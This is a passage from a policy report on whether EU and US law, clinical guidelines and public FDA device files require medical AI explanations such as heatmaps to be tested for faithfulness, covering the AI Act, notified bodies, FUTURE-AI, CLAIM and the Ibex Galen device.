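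Localisation evidence does much less to meet the duty on anomalies. If a pneumonia model relies on traces left by portable scanners, a heatmap that colours the lungs could overlap well with the experts' markings and still hide this reliance, which is the anomaly Article 14 is supposed to help the radiologist detect. A notified body that took this part of the article seriously would have good reason to ask for a faithfulness test, though it could also accept subgroup accuracy figures and a list of known failures.

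The duty on automation bias is easier to meet. Users must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and a warning in the instructions or a training session might be enough for that. The manufacturer does not have to show that its explanation reduces over-reliance.

### Accuracy and the technical file

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. A notified body could ask for test results on data from new hospitals and different scanners, and on noisy images. It would normally apply these requirements to the diagnosis, in which case a heatmap would not help to meet them.

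They could extend to the heatmap if it is part of the product's intended purpose. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, which it takes from the manufacturer's instructions, technical file, and promotional and sales materials. If a manufacturer promises in a brochure that its product will show doctors why the AI flagged a scan, that promise might therefore count against it even if its instructions are more careful. This argument is untested, but it would give a notified body a reason to check how accurately the heatmap explains the model.

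Annex IV of the AI Act requires more detailed technical documentation than the US special controls do. The documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. A notified body could learn from this how the developer built and trained the network, but probably not which part of a given scan affected the output.

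Two points in Annex IV concern explanations more directly. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the output. Point 2(g) requires the manufacturer's testing procedures, signed test reports, and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the "other relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Articles 13 and 14. A manufacturer should therefore be able to say how it measured whether the system's output can be interpreted, and point 4 requires it to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate.

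A notified body could most easily object to localisation evidence on this point, by asking why overlap with an expert's outline is an appropriate metric for a heatmap that the manufacturer presents as the reason for a score. But Annex IV does not prescribe a metric, so a manufacturer that presents the heatmap as a way to locate the lesion has a reasonable answer. Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

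The Act can also catch shortcuts without relying on explanations. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the intended patients and to take account of the setting in which hospitals will use the system. A notified body could ask whether all the pneumonia cases came from one hospital. If the training data fall short, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. For shortcuts with an obvious source in the data, checking the data may work better than asking for a heatmap.

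### What notified bodies can demand

For medical devices, the notified body will check the AI Act requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment. Annex VII of the AI Act allows it full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary. The notified body can also require further evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.

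A notified body could use these powers to test a heatmap by removing the regions it ranks highest and checking whether the model's score falls. This only requires running the model on altered scans. A second test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones to see whether the heatmap changes, and it requires access to the model itself. Annex VII allows this access only on a reasoned request, where it is necessary and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

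EU notified bodies will have the legal means to test faithfulness, but no provision instructs them to, and a manufacturer could challenge a demand for a test the law doesn't name. The notified bodies' files are also confidential, so outsiders can't easily learn what they asked for.

Many products may not receive even this much scrutiny. Under the device regulation, notified bodies examine the technical files of only a sample of class IIa and IIb devices. Before issuing a certificate, they must assess at least one representative device from each category in class IIa and from each generic device group in class IIb. MDCG confirms that sampling will continue under the AI Act. A notified body could therefore certify a manufacturer's range of products without examining the technical file of the product that shows heatmaps.

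Retraining raises the same difficulty as in the United States. If the manufacturer described a change in advance and the notified body assessed it at the outset, the change does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. The manufacturer's plan could include retesting the heatmaps after each retraining, but the Act does not require this. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers periodically and may run additional tests during these audits, so they could check the heatmaps then.

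### How much does "interpret" require?

Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), endorsed by the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, describes transparency and explainability as "binding obligations" for high-risk medical AI. Under the guidance, manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the AI's "logic, limitations, and behaviour", and must design the system so that deployers can understand how it reaches its outputs. The guidance also states that the conformity assessment must verify the transparency requirements.

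Read literally, the MDCG guidance calls for an understanding of how the system reaches its outputs, while Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act refer only to interpreting them. An explanation that misrepresents the model cannot provide that understanding, so the guidance seems to imply that explanations must be faithful, but it names no test for faithfulness. It also asks for interpretation tools that make outputs "meaningful and trustworthy", and a plausible heatmap could seem to do this even if it is unfaithful. MDCG leaves manufacturers flexibility in choosing validation methods, while noting that the Act adds transparency and human oversight to what they must validate.

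The guidance states that it is not legally binding and does not represent the Commission's official position. Only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reach a similar view more systematically in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. A legal expert on the team reviewed the Act's provisions on explanations, and the team translated each into properties that an explanation would need. They conclude that under Articles 13 and 14, an explanation must not omit features that influenced the output, and should preferably not include features that had no influence. Both are aspects of faithfulness. They consider consistency mandatory too. For the technical documentation, they consider both aspects of faithfulness mandatory.

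They then rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced first estimates, and the team revised all of them after reviewing the literature. To turn the ratings into a score for a given article, they divide each by five and take a weighted average within each group of properties:

w = Σ λₛ × score(s) / Σ λₛ

The weight λₛ is 1 if the article makes property s mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partially required. SHAP, which gives each input a share of the prediction, is rated 5 out of 5 for including only relevant features, 5 for omitting none, and 3 for completeness. These properties have weights of 0.75, 1 and 0.75, so SHAP's faithfulness score for Articles 13 and 14 is (0.75 + 1 + 0.45) / 2.5 = 0.88. Its consistency score is 0.80. The average of the two scores, 0.84, is the highest of the ten methods. Changing the weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the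 ranking.

These figures are expert opinions about methods in general. Sovrano and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of any explanation on a medical device, and they warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. SHAP's top ratings apply to exact values, but developers often use approximations, which can be less faithful. The ten methods do not include Grad-CAM or similar heatmaps because the team considered only methods that work with any type of model. A notified body reviewing a chest X-ray product could use their legal argument but not their scores.

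The legal argument is open to doubt. Articles 13 and 14 do not mention faithfulness, and a clinician can interpret a calibrated score correctly without knowing the reason for it. The qualifications "where applicable" and "for example" also suggest that legislators did not intend to require explanations from every product. However, under Article 14, users are expected to detect anomalies, and a product that shows a false reason makes this harder.

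A narrower reading fits the text better. The Act probably doesn't require a manufacturer to provide an explanation for each patient. But if the manufacturer offers one as a tool for interpreting the output, it should have to show that the explanation is faithful, because a false explanation cannot help users interpret the output "correctly". This requirement would apply only to products that display explanations, and some manufacturers might remove the explanations in response.

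### Patients' rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes with high-risk AI. It covers only systems in Annex III (summary in Eduverse, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*). Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, border control and the administration of justice. Most diagnostic devices are instead high-risk because they are medical products that need a notified body's assessment. Someone refused a loan might therefore have a claim under Article 86, but a patient whose mammogram an AI product misread normally would not.

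Emergency patient triage is an exception because Annex III lists it. If a triage system is also a medical device, the manufacturer follows the device assessment procedure. That rule concerns how the product reaches the market and does not obviously remove the patient's right to an explanation.

Where Article 86 applies, the hospital must give the patient "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Sovrano and colleagues interpret this as requiring a faithful explanation of the individual output. A hospital might instead explain that the software ranked the patient as low priority and that a nurse confirmed the ranking after checking the patient's pulse and temperature. This covers the AI's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining how the model calculated the ranking.

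EU law comes closest to requiring faithfulness in a data protection ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result.

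The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of a procedure that the system did not follow. The Court also held that providing a complex formula is not enough, because the person has to be able to understand the information. It suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Clinicians would want roughly the same from a diagnostic product, an explanation that is true and that they can understand.

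However, the right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It usually doesn't apply when a radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. In an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same applies when a hospital routinely follows an AI score, but applying a ruling on lending to a doctor's diagnosis would extend it considerably.

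The ruling also applies after a system has been used, and it benefits the person whose data was processed. It gives the radiologist no right to an explanation and does not require explanations to be faithful before a device can be sold. The Court did not set out a technical test. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

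### The missing standards

Laws of this kind usually leave technical detail to harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. A standard on transparency and human oversight would therefore be the obvious place to specify a test of faithfulness.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites delays in the standards as one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. It also instructs the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. In 2025, MDCG mentioned work on a harmonised standard for data and bias, but did not mention one for testing explanations.

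Without a harmonised standard, a manufacturer must describe in its technical file the solutions it adopted instead. For a heatmap, it can propose localisation evidence, and the notified body decides whether to object. A future standard could make objections easier by specifying a faithfulness test. It could also make them harder by requiring only a description of the explanation method, since a manufacturer could then claim the presumption of conformity without testing its heatmap.

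### When the duties start, and whether they will last

The amending regulation keeps medical devices under the AI Act but delays manufacturers' duties by a year from the original start date of 2 August 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on applying the Act alongside product laws |
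| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product laws offer equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |

Products already on sale may be exempt for much longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A heatmap product launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Articles 13 and 14. In 2025 MDCG had taken the stricter view that every unit placed on the market after the start date had to comply.

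The Commission can limit an AI Act requirement only where a product law protects people at least as well. The device regulation already covers risk management and software validation in some detail, so there is a case for limiting the AI Act duties that duplicate it. The case is weak for the duties on interpreting output, because Annex I of the device regulation has no equivalent for professional users. Manufacturers could still cite MDCG, which argues that the device regulation's general requirements already include transparency.

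A larger change may come from the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the device regulation itself. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI by moving devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Articles 13, 14 and 15 do not apply directly to products in Section B. Similar requirements bind manufacturers only once the EU has written them into the product law.

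Parliament and Council must both agree to the reform. In the July regulation, they moved machinery to Section B, which took it out of the AI Act's direct application, but left medical devices in Section A. Taylor Wessing expected the reform of the device rules to be the main forum for settling how those rules fit with the AI Act.

The European Union requires the Commission to add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those in the AI Act, including the ones on transparency and human oversight. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. If legislators followed this model for medical devices, the duty to make output interpretable could continue under the device regulation. Legislators could also specify how manufacturers must test the explanations they display.

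## What clinical guidelines and professional bodies ask for

Neither US nor EU law prescribes a test for explanations, so manufacturers have to find one elsewhere, most obviously in the guidelines, journal checklists and policy statements that developers, researchers and hospitals already use. Some of these go further than the law and list faithfulness, or something close to it, as a property to measure. But none is binding or sets a minimum score for explanations, and the most detailed guideline ranks testing explanations among its lowest priorities.

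### Broad principles and an outside judge

The World Health Organization (WHO) published six ethical principles for health AI in 2021. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, summarizes one of them as ensuring "transparency and explainability". This principle does not specify any of the four properties, so a manufacturer could claim to follow it by publishing error rates or by adding a heatmap that radiologists like.

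In its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models (language models that also accept images and other data), WHO warned that these models can encourage automation bias among health professionals. This is a concern about usefulness, because a fluent rationale for a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor's decision worse. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show clinicians some wrong diagnoses, both with and without the rationale.

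The 2025 policy of the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, calls for a third party rather than the developer to decide whether a clinical AI tool is explainable. This seems sensible, since a developer can pick whichever measure makes its product look best, which for a heatmap will often be overlap with the lesion. But a third party still needs a method and, like a notified body, access to the model. Without that access, it could do little more than judge plausibility, meaning whether the explanations look reasonable.

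### FUTURE-AI

WHO wrote its 2021 report for health ministries and government agencies and did not go into technical detail. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) gives developers more practical guidance, with 30 recommendations that 117 experts from 50 countries approved after eight rounds of feedback and voting. Its explainability principle is that tools should provide "clinically meaningful information about the logic behind the AI decisions". This wording suggests that explanations should be both plausible ("clinically meaningful") and faithful ("the logic behind").

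Before building a tool, developers should agree with its users on whether it needs explanations and, if so, what the explanations are for. Lekadir and colleagues consider explanations critical for diagnosis but unnecessary for software that only outlines structures in an image.

Developers should later evaluate the explanations, beginning with "computational methods to assess the correctness of the explanations". They should study the effects on users' satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance only after that. Starting with correctness makes sense because an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model.

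The suggested measures cover all four properties:

- Plausibility: expert panels review the explanations, or developers compare them with clinical guidelines.
- Faithfulness: developers measure fidelity and completeness.
- Consistency: developers disturb the input, for example with noise, and see whether the explanation holds steady.
- Usefulness: researchers measure clinicians' confidence, and their performance with and without the tool.

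As with the reader studies that the FDA accepts, the comparison with and without the tool cannot isolate what the explanation contributed.

One suggestion is that developers check that explanations are clinically meaningful, partly by confirming that the explanations do not point to shortcuts. This could backfire, because a faithful heatmap has to reveal any shortcut the model uses. A developer who treats the shortcut as a fault in the heatmap might switch to a method that hides it, which would leave the model just as unsafe. The check works only if developers treat the shortcut as a fault in the model.

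The experts also rated each recommendation as "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate ratings for research tools and for tools ready to deploy. For deployable tools, 26 of the 30 are highly recommended. The other four are evaluating explanations, collecting data on patients' attributes, using community standards and addressing social issues. Defining the need for explanations is highly recommended, so a developer could meet the stronger recommendation by holding workshops with radiologists and agreeing that they want heatmaps, without testing any heatmaps.

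Lekadir and colleagues give no passing score for any measure of an explanation, partly because they avoided imposing specific techniques. Their experts had objected in an early survey to recommendations that did so. They do give an example threshold for fairness, where the rate of positive results should differ between groups by no more than 0.1. They could have offered a similar example for faithfulness, such as requiring a heatmap to beat random deletion by a stated margin.

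The panel also considered recommending third-party clinical evaluations but decided they were impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. This objection applies less to the AMA's position, because an outside laboratory could test faithfulness on stored scans, without the patients and clinicians that a clinical evaluation needs.

### What journals ask authors to report

Researchers who publish a study of medical AI usually follow a reporting checklist, which sets out what a paper should describe. The checklist closest to diagnostic imaging is CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti updated with a panel of 72 specialists in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2024). Under item 31, researchers who use an explanation method should describe it, give its parameters and "[d]escribe how these methods were validated in the current study".

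The word "validated" is a problem because Item 31 does not specify what a heatmap should be validated against. Tejani and colleagues themselves discourage the term "validation" as ambiguous, because machine learning researchers use it for tuning a model, while doctors may take it to mean testing against the truth. One team could report that two radiologists found its heatmaps reasonable, and another could report that deleting the highlighted regions lowered the model's score. Both could tick "Yes", although only the second would have tested faithfulness.

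CLAIM is much stricter about the diagnoses used as the reference standard. Five items cover how the researchers obtained them, including who annotated the images and how much the annotators disagreed. The request for parameters is still useful because, if the researchers also release their model, others can regenerate the heatmaps and run the tests the researchers left out.

The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine has a checklist for peer reviewers, *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2025). One item is whether a study "[u]ses explainability methods to demonstrate a reasonable and/or new explanation". An explanation is reasonable if it fits what the reviewer already believes, so this is a plausibility standard. "New" allows for unexpected explanations, but a reviewer who sees a heatmap highlighting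 the corner of an X-ray cannot tell a discovery from a shortcut or a faulty heatmap. The paper gives example paragraphs for most of the methods items, but not for this one. The item probably also encourages researchers to publish their tidiest heatmaps.

Three other checklists cover different kinds of study, and they have less bearing on explanations:

- CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, it adds 14 items to the general checklist for trials and calls for "clear descriptions of the AI intervention". Investigators should specify the AI's output and explain how it contributed to clinical decisions. What they have to explain is how clinicians used the output, not how the model produced it.
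- DECIDE-AI is for early clinical studies of decision support. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four concerns as clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, suggests that even the abstract should mention the "human factors evaluated". The nearest of the four properties is usefulness.
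- TRIPOD+AI, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), is for "clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning methods". It concerns the prediction, so it promotes transparency about the model and does not set a standard for explanations.

A trial that followed CONSORT-AI could still isolate the effect of an explanation by withholding it from one group of clinicians. But the investigators would have to choose that design themselves, because a reporting checklist covers only what they write up.

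Authors often omit items that the checklists cover. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies against CLAIM, and their methods sections averaged only 19.8 of 38 points. Researchers also seem to check plausibility far more often than faithfulness. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* reviewed 59 studies of models trained on labelled molecular data to classify breast cancers. In 25 of them, researchers checked whether the results made biological sense, for example by seeing whether the selected genes belonged to known pathways. Only one study explicitly tested the stability, fidelity or robustness of its explanations. Such tests were just as rare in the radiology studies mentioned earlier.

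### Putting technical robustness first

Savage, Sulam and colleagues go further in a framework published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026. They hold that a clinically useful explanation must be technically robust, suit its users and match the clinical task, and that robustness is the foundation for the other two. A robust method identifies meaningful features in the image, shows how they influence the prediction, and responds logically when the input or the model changes. These requirements cover plausibility, faithfulness and consistency, and include the check with random weights, which some heatmaps fail.

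The framework distinguishes two claims about a region that a heatmap highlights. The region is sufficient if the model gives the same prediction from that region alone, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and either patch alone would keep the model's score high. A heatmap that marks only the left lung would pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity, because the model can still use the right lung. A manufacturer should therefore state which claim it is making before anyone chooses a test.

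The type of explanation that suits a task also limits how reviewers can assess it. A heatmap can help a radiologist plan a biopsy, but estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray involves no single abnormality to locate. Similar past cases or counterfactual images suit that task better, and a reviewer could not assess them by their overlap with an expert's outline.

Savage and colleagues make a riskier suggestion about users, which is that developers could use clinicians' feedback to adapt the style, detail or timing of explanations. Clinicians can say which explanation they find clearer or more convincing, but not which one matches the model's calculation. Training on their preferences could therefore make explanations more plausible and less faithful. The framework partly addresses this by requiring new reliability checks as the explanations change.

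It gives hospitals the lead in local validation and monitoring. Hospitals would depend heavily on vendors for this, because they do not normally get the weights of the models they buy. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly advises radiologists to consult quantitative validation data and raise the discrepancy with the vendor when two explanation methods sharply disagree. This advice helps only if the vendor has tested its explanations.

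### Explanations in NHS safety files

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, and a clinical safety case, which sets out why the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither standard specifies what evidence an AI product should provide about its reasoning. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to these documents at five checkpoints: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying its release and monitoring it afterwards.

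Under the proposal, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM heatmaps count as evidence. For language models, so do displays of attention, which highlight the words the model weighted most heavily while producing its answer. Gigiu recommends reporting how stable these outputs are, since SHAP and LIME can vary with the sampling, and checking that they agree with clinical expectations. The safety file would therefore contain evidence that the outputs are consistent and plausible.

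It would not have to contain evidence of faithfulness. Gigiu acknowledges this concern and treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance and bias. But the same proposal also calls them "core safety evidence". If an explanation misrepresents the model, it cannot corroborate anything about how the model reasons, even alongside other tests.

Gigiu's worked example is a simulated model that predicts sepsis. SHAP indicates that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The developer logs the hazard and retrains the model on additional data. SHAP then shows a better balance, and LIME explanations agree with what doctors would expect. These results go into the safety case as evidence that the model is valid.

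But the hazard was that the model would miss patients, and the direct check on the repair is to count missed atypical cases before and after retraining. If SHAP and LIME described the model wrongly, the file could record a repair that never happened. The proposal does include "sensitivity and counterfactual checks" during validation, in which the developer changes an input and sees whether the output changes. Their stated purpose is to verify that a safety measure works, but with little extra effort the developer could use the same runs to test whether the inputs that SHAP ranks highest affect the score most.

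Nobody has yet tried the framework in a live NHS setting. Its most useful feature may be that it gives explanations a place in files that manufacturers and hospitals already have to maintain. Those files could also include the result of a faithfulness test.

The table lists the property that each text comes closest to having someone measure.

| Text | Property | Test specified | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
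| WHO principles, 2021 | None singled out | None | None |
| AMA policy, 2025 | Explainability in general, judged by a third party | None | None |
| FUTURE-AI, Lekadir and colleagues | All four | Examples only, such as fidelity measures and user tests | None |
| CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues | Left to authors | Any "validation" | None |
| Reviewer checklist, Kline and colleagues | Plausibility | Reviewer's judgement | None |
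| CONSORT-AI | None; covers how clinicians used the output | None for explanations | None |
| DECIDE-AI | Usefulness, of the whole system | Evaluation of human factors | None |
| TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues | None; covers the prediction | None for explanations | None |
| Radiology framework, 2026 | Faithfulness and consistency first | Sanity checks; sufficiency and necessity | None |
| NHS proposal, Gigiu | Plausibility and consistency | Clinical review; stability measures | None |

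## What the public files of authorised devices show

Manufacturers may test their explanations, and reviewers may ask them to, even though no rule or guideline prescribes a test. Outsiders can look for evidence of such tests in the documents that regulators and manufacturers publish, but these seldom mention an explanation. When manufacturers report testing a heatmap or box, they usually compared it with regions that experts marked, or measured how well clinicians read images with the device. Researchers who have audited the documents do not report finding a test of faithfulness.

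### What the FDA publishes

For most devices cleared through the 510(k) route, the FDA's database includes a summary written by the manufacturer. For some, it also includes a decision summary, in which the agency describes the evidence it reviewed. The full submission is confidential. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* covers 1,227 AI device summaries, which average 11.3 pages and range from 3 to 77.

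A manufacturer can file a statement instead of a summary, promising to supply safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. Artera did this for a breast cancer product that the FDA cleared in May 2026, although the agency lists its own decision summary.

The public documents often omit information more basic than how well an explanation performed. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, neither the summary nor a peer-reviewed paper reported the study design or timing for most devices. The FDA's reviewers presumably knew how those studies were designed, so a summary that doesn't mention a heatmap test is only weak evidence that nobody ran one.

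### What clinicians see on the screen

In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) give the most detailed count of explanations in US products. They started with ten FDA product codes, which identify types of device, for software that helps clinicians detect, diagnose or prioritise disease in medical images. They read the public summary of every product with one of those codes and recorded its intended use and outputs. Two researchers checked each product and consulted online documentation where a summary was ambiguous. They excluded products that did not use deep learning.

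This left 140 clearances from January 2016 to October 2023, covering 104 products. Triage software made up 59% of the products, and the most common type of explanation was "none". The two results are connected because US rules do not allow triage software to mark the image. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage devices, so none of them could show a radiologist where the suspected bleed was. The high count for "none" is therefore due more to the popularity of the triage category than to manufacturers' reluctance to explain their models.

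Among products that offered an explanation, localisation was by far the most common type. Five products described a finding in words, such as calling a lesion "round", and five gave a measurement, such as the lesion's size. One showed similar past cases, and none offered a counterfactual image.

McNamara and colleagues assessed explainability "from a user interface perspective" by counting outputs that could help a clinician understand or trust the core prediction. A bounding box counts under this definition, but 19% of the products were detection software, for which the box is the core prediction rather than an explanation of it.

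McNamara and colleagues note that localisation conveys the "where" of a prediction, while other types convey aspects of "why" or "what". If localisation is excluded, at most 11 of the 104 products offered an explanation. Excluding all localisation is probably too strict, since some of the outputs may have been heatmaps that the manufacturer presented as the reason for a score. The remaining 11 may also include products that don't explain their predictions, because a product can measure a nodule in a separate step that has no effect on its cancer score.

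The count covers what products displayed but not whether anyone had tested the display. It is also becoming dated, because most AI devices on the FDA's current list were authorised from 2023 onward, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Counterfactual images or written rationales may have reached the market since.

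### How often summaries mention an explanation

A more recent audit found far fewer explanations. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, retrieved 1,105 summaries of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025 and searched them for words such as "explainability", "robustness" and "repeatability". Seven researchers then judged whether each match amounted to evidence on one of the six principles in the FUTURE-AI guideline. Only five of the 1,105 summaries used the word "explainability", and only 18 contained evidence on it, compared with 299 on robustness.

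Of all 1,105 summaries, 18 (1.6%) mention explanations. Salih and colleagues report this as 3.5% because they count only 519 summaries, having excluded 586 that contained no evidence related to their criteria. The 1.6% figure is the better measure of how often manufacturers mention explanations. There was no clear improvement over time. Among the 519, the annual share never exceeded 5.5%, and it was zero in 2023.

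The audit counted a summary if it disclosed an interpretable output, such as a saliency map or highlighted regions of importance, whether or not the manufacturer had tested it. This was more lenient than the FUTURE-AI guideline it was based on, which recommends evaluating explanations. Presumably, fewer than 18 summaries report a test of an explanation.

McNamara and colleagues found about 20 detection products among only 104, and would count all the detection products as offering localisation. This seems inconsistent with what Salih and colleagues found, probably because Salih and colleagues did not treat most boxes as explanations. Their published list of search terms also lacks "heatmap" and "box", although they manually checked summaries that had no keyword matches. Anyone who quotes a figure for how many authorised devices are "explainable" should therefore say whether it includes boxes.

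Other auditors did not look for explanations. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* records details of each device's architecture, performance and patient demographics, but has no data field for explanations.

Salih and colleagues caution that they did not see confidential submissions, so missing evidence does not prove that a manufacturer neglected a principle.

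### A heatmap for prostate biopsies

Individual files can show what a manufacturer tested. Galen Second Read, from the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics, looks for prostate cancer in biopsies that a pathologist has already judged benign. The software flags any scanned slide whose score passes a threshold and displays the score with a heatmap, in which red means a high likelihood of cancer and blue a low one. The pathologist can then change the diagnosis, reject the flag or order more tests.

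The FDA published both Ibex's summary of this device and its own decision summary. In the Ibex summary, which the FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter, Ibex says it compared the heatmap with pathologists' judgements of where the cancer was. It describes the marked area as "consistent" with those judgements and concludes that the localisation is accurate and precise. It gives no figures for this comparison, although it reports the accuracy of the software's slide-level results to a tenth of a percentage point.

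*AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026), a comparison of four pathology submissions by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives the missing figures. On average, the whole coloured area of Ibex's heatmap covered 98.7% of the cancer. A heatmap that coloured the entire slide would score 100% on this measure, so Ibex also tested the "warmest" part of the map. That part had a positive predictive value of 99.6%, meaning it almost always marked cancer.

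Ibex sells the product as Ibex Prostate Detect. In a Business Wire release, the company advertises a 99.6% positive predictive value "for cancer heatmap accuracy" without saying that the figure applies only to the warmest part of the heatmap. A pathologist could easily assume that it applies to every coloured area.

Both steps measure plausibility. The FDA's rule for this type of device suggests this kind of evidence. As reproduced in Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, the rule gives heatmaps as an example of an output to assess and a localisation study as an example of how to assess it. Paige Prostate, the older device on which Ibex based its equivalence claim, marks a single point instead of displaying a heatmap, but its manufacturer reported much the same kind of evidence. Innolitics reports that the software flagged the slide and placed the point inside the area marked as cancer in 294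 of 311 cancer slides.

Ibex's summary does not explain how the software makes the heatmap, so readers cannot tell from it whether the heatmap is faithful. It would be faithful if the software calculated the slide's score from the likelihoods shown on the map, but it might not be if a separate method produced the map.

Ibex also ran a reader study in which 12 pathologists read slides from 772 cases with and without the device. Three pathologists read each case. With the device, they detected 93.9% of cancers, up from 90.5%, but correctly identified 87.9% of benign cases, down from 91.1%. As in other reader studies of this kind, the result applies to the whole product, not the heatmap alone.

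Pathologists initially missed a cancer in 113 readings and corrected the diagnosis in 41 of them after using the software. One pathologist corrected eight of nine misses, and two corrected none. Ibex does not report in its summary how many of the 113 slides the software flagged. The two who corrected none may have seen a correct heatmap and rejected it, or the software may never have shown them one.

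The Galen files also show that an omission from a public document does not prove that the evidence does not exist. Ibex's summary mentions a heatmap test without giving its results, which were available elsewhere. A faithfulness test could likewise be in a confidential submission. Still, manufacturers have a commercial reason to publicise good results, as Ibex did with its 99.6%. If they routinely tested faithfulness, some would probably advertise it.

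### Boxes in reader studies

For products that draw boxes, the main evidence is often a reader study. When ChestView US detects something on a chest X-ray, it produces a copy of the image with the findings listed above it and a box around each suspicious region, according to the file reposted by Innolitics. The manufacturer measured how well readers separated patients with a finding from those without it, using AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The device raised AUC by 0.158 for emergency physicians and 0.057 for radiologists, according to the same file.

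Siemens tested localisation more directly for its prostate MRI software. Its study of 340 cases and 12 radiologists, described in Innolitics' *Prostate MR AI (VA10A)*, measured both whether the radiologists detected cancer and how well they located lesions. In the most inclusive analysis, AUC for detection rose from 0.676 to 0.701, and the localisation score rose by 0.035. The localisation score is more relevant to a display that points at lesions, because a reader can correctly suspect cancer while looking at the wrong spot.

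Reader studies also do not measure effects on patients' health. In August 2026, a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had pre-authorisation evidence on whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

### What European vendors disclose

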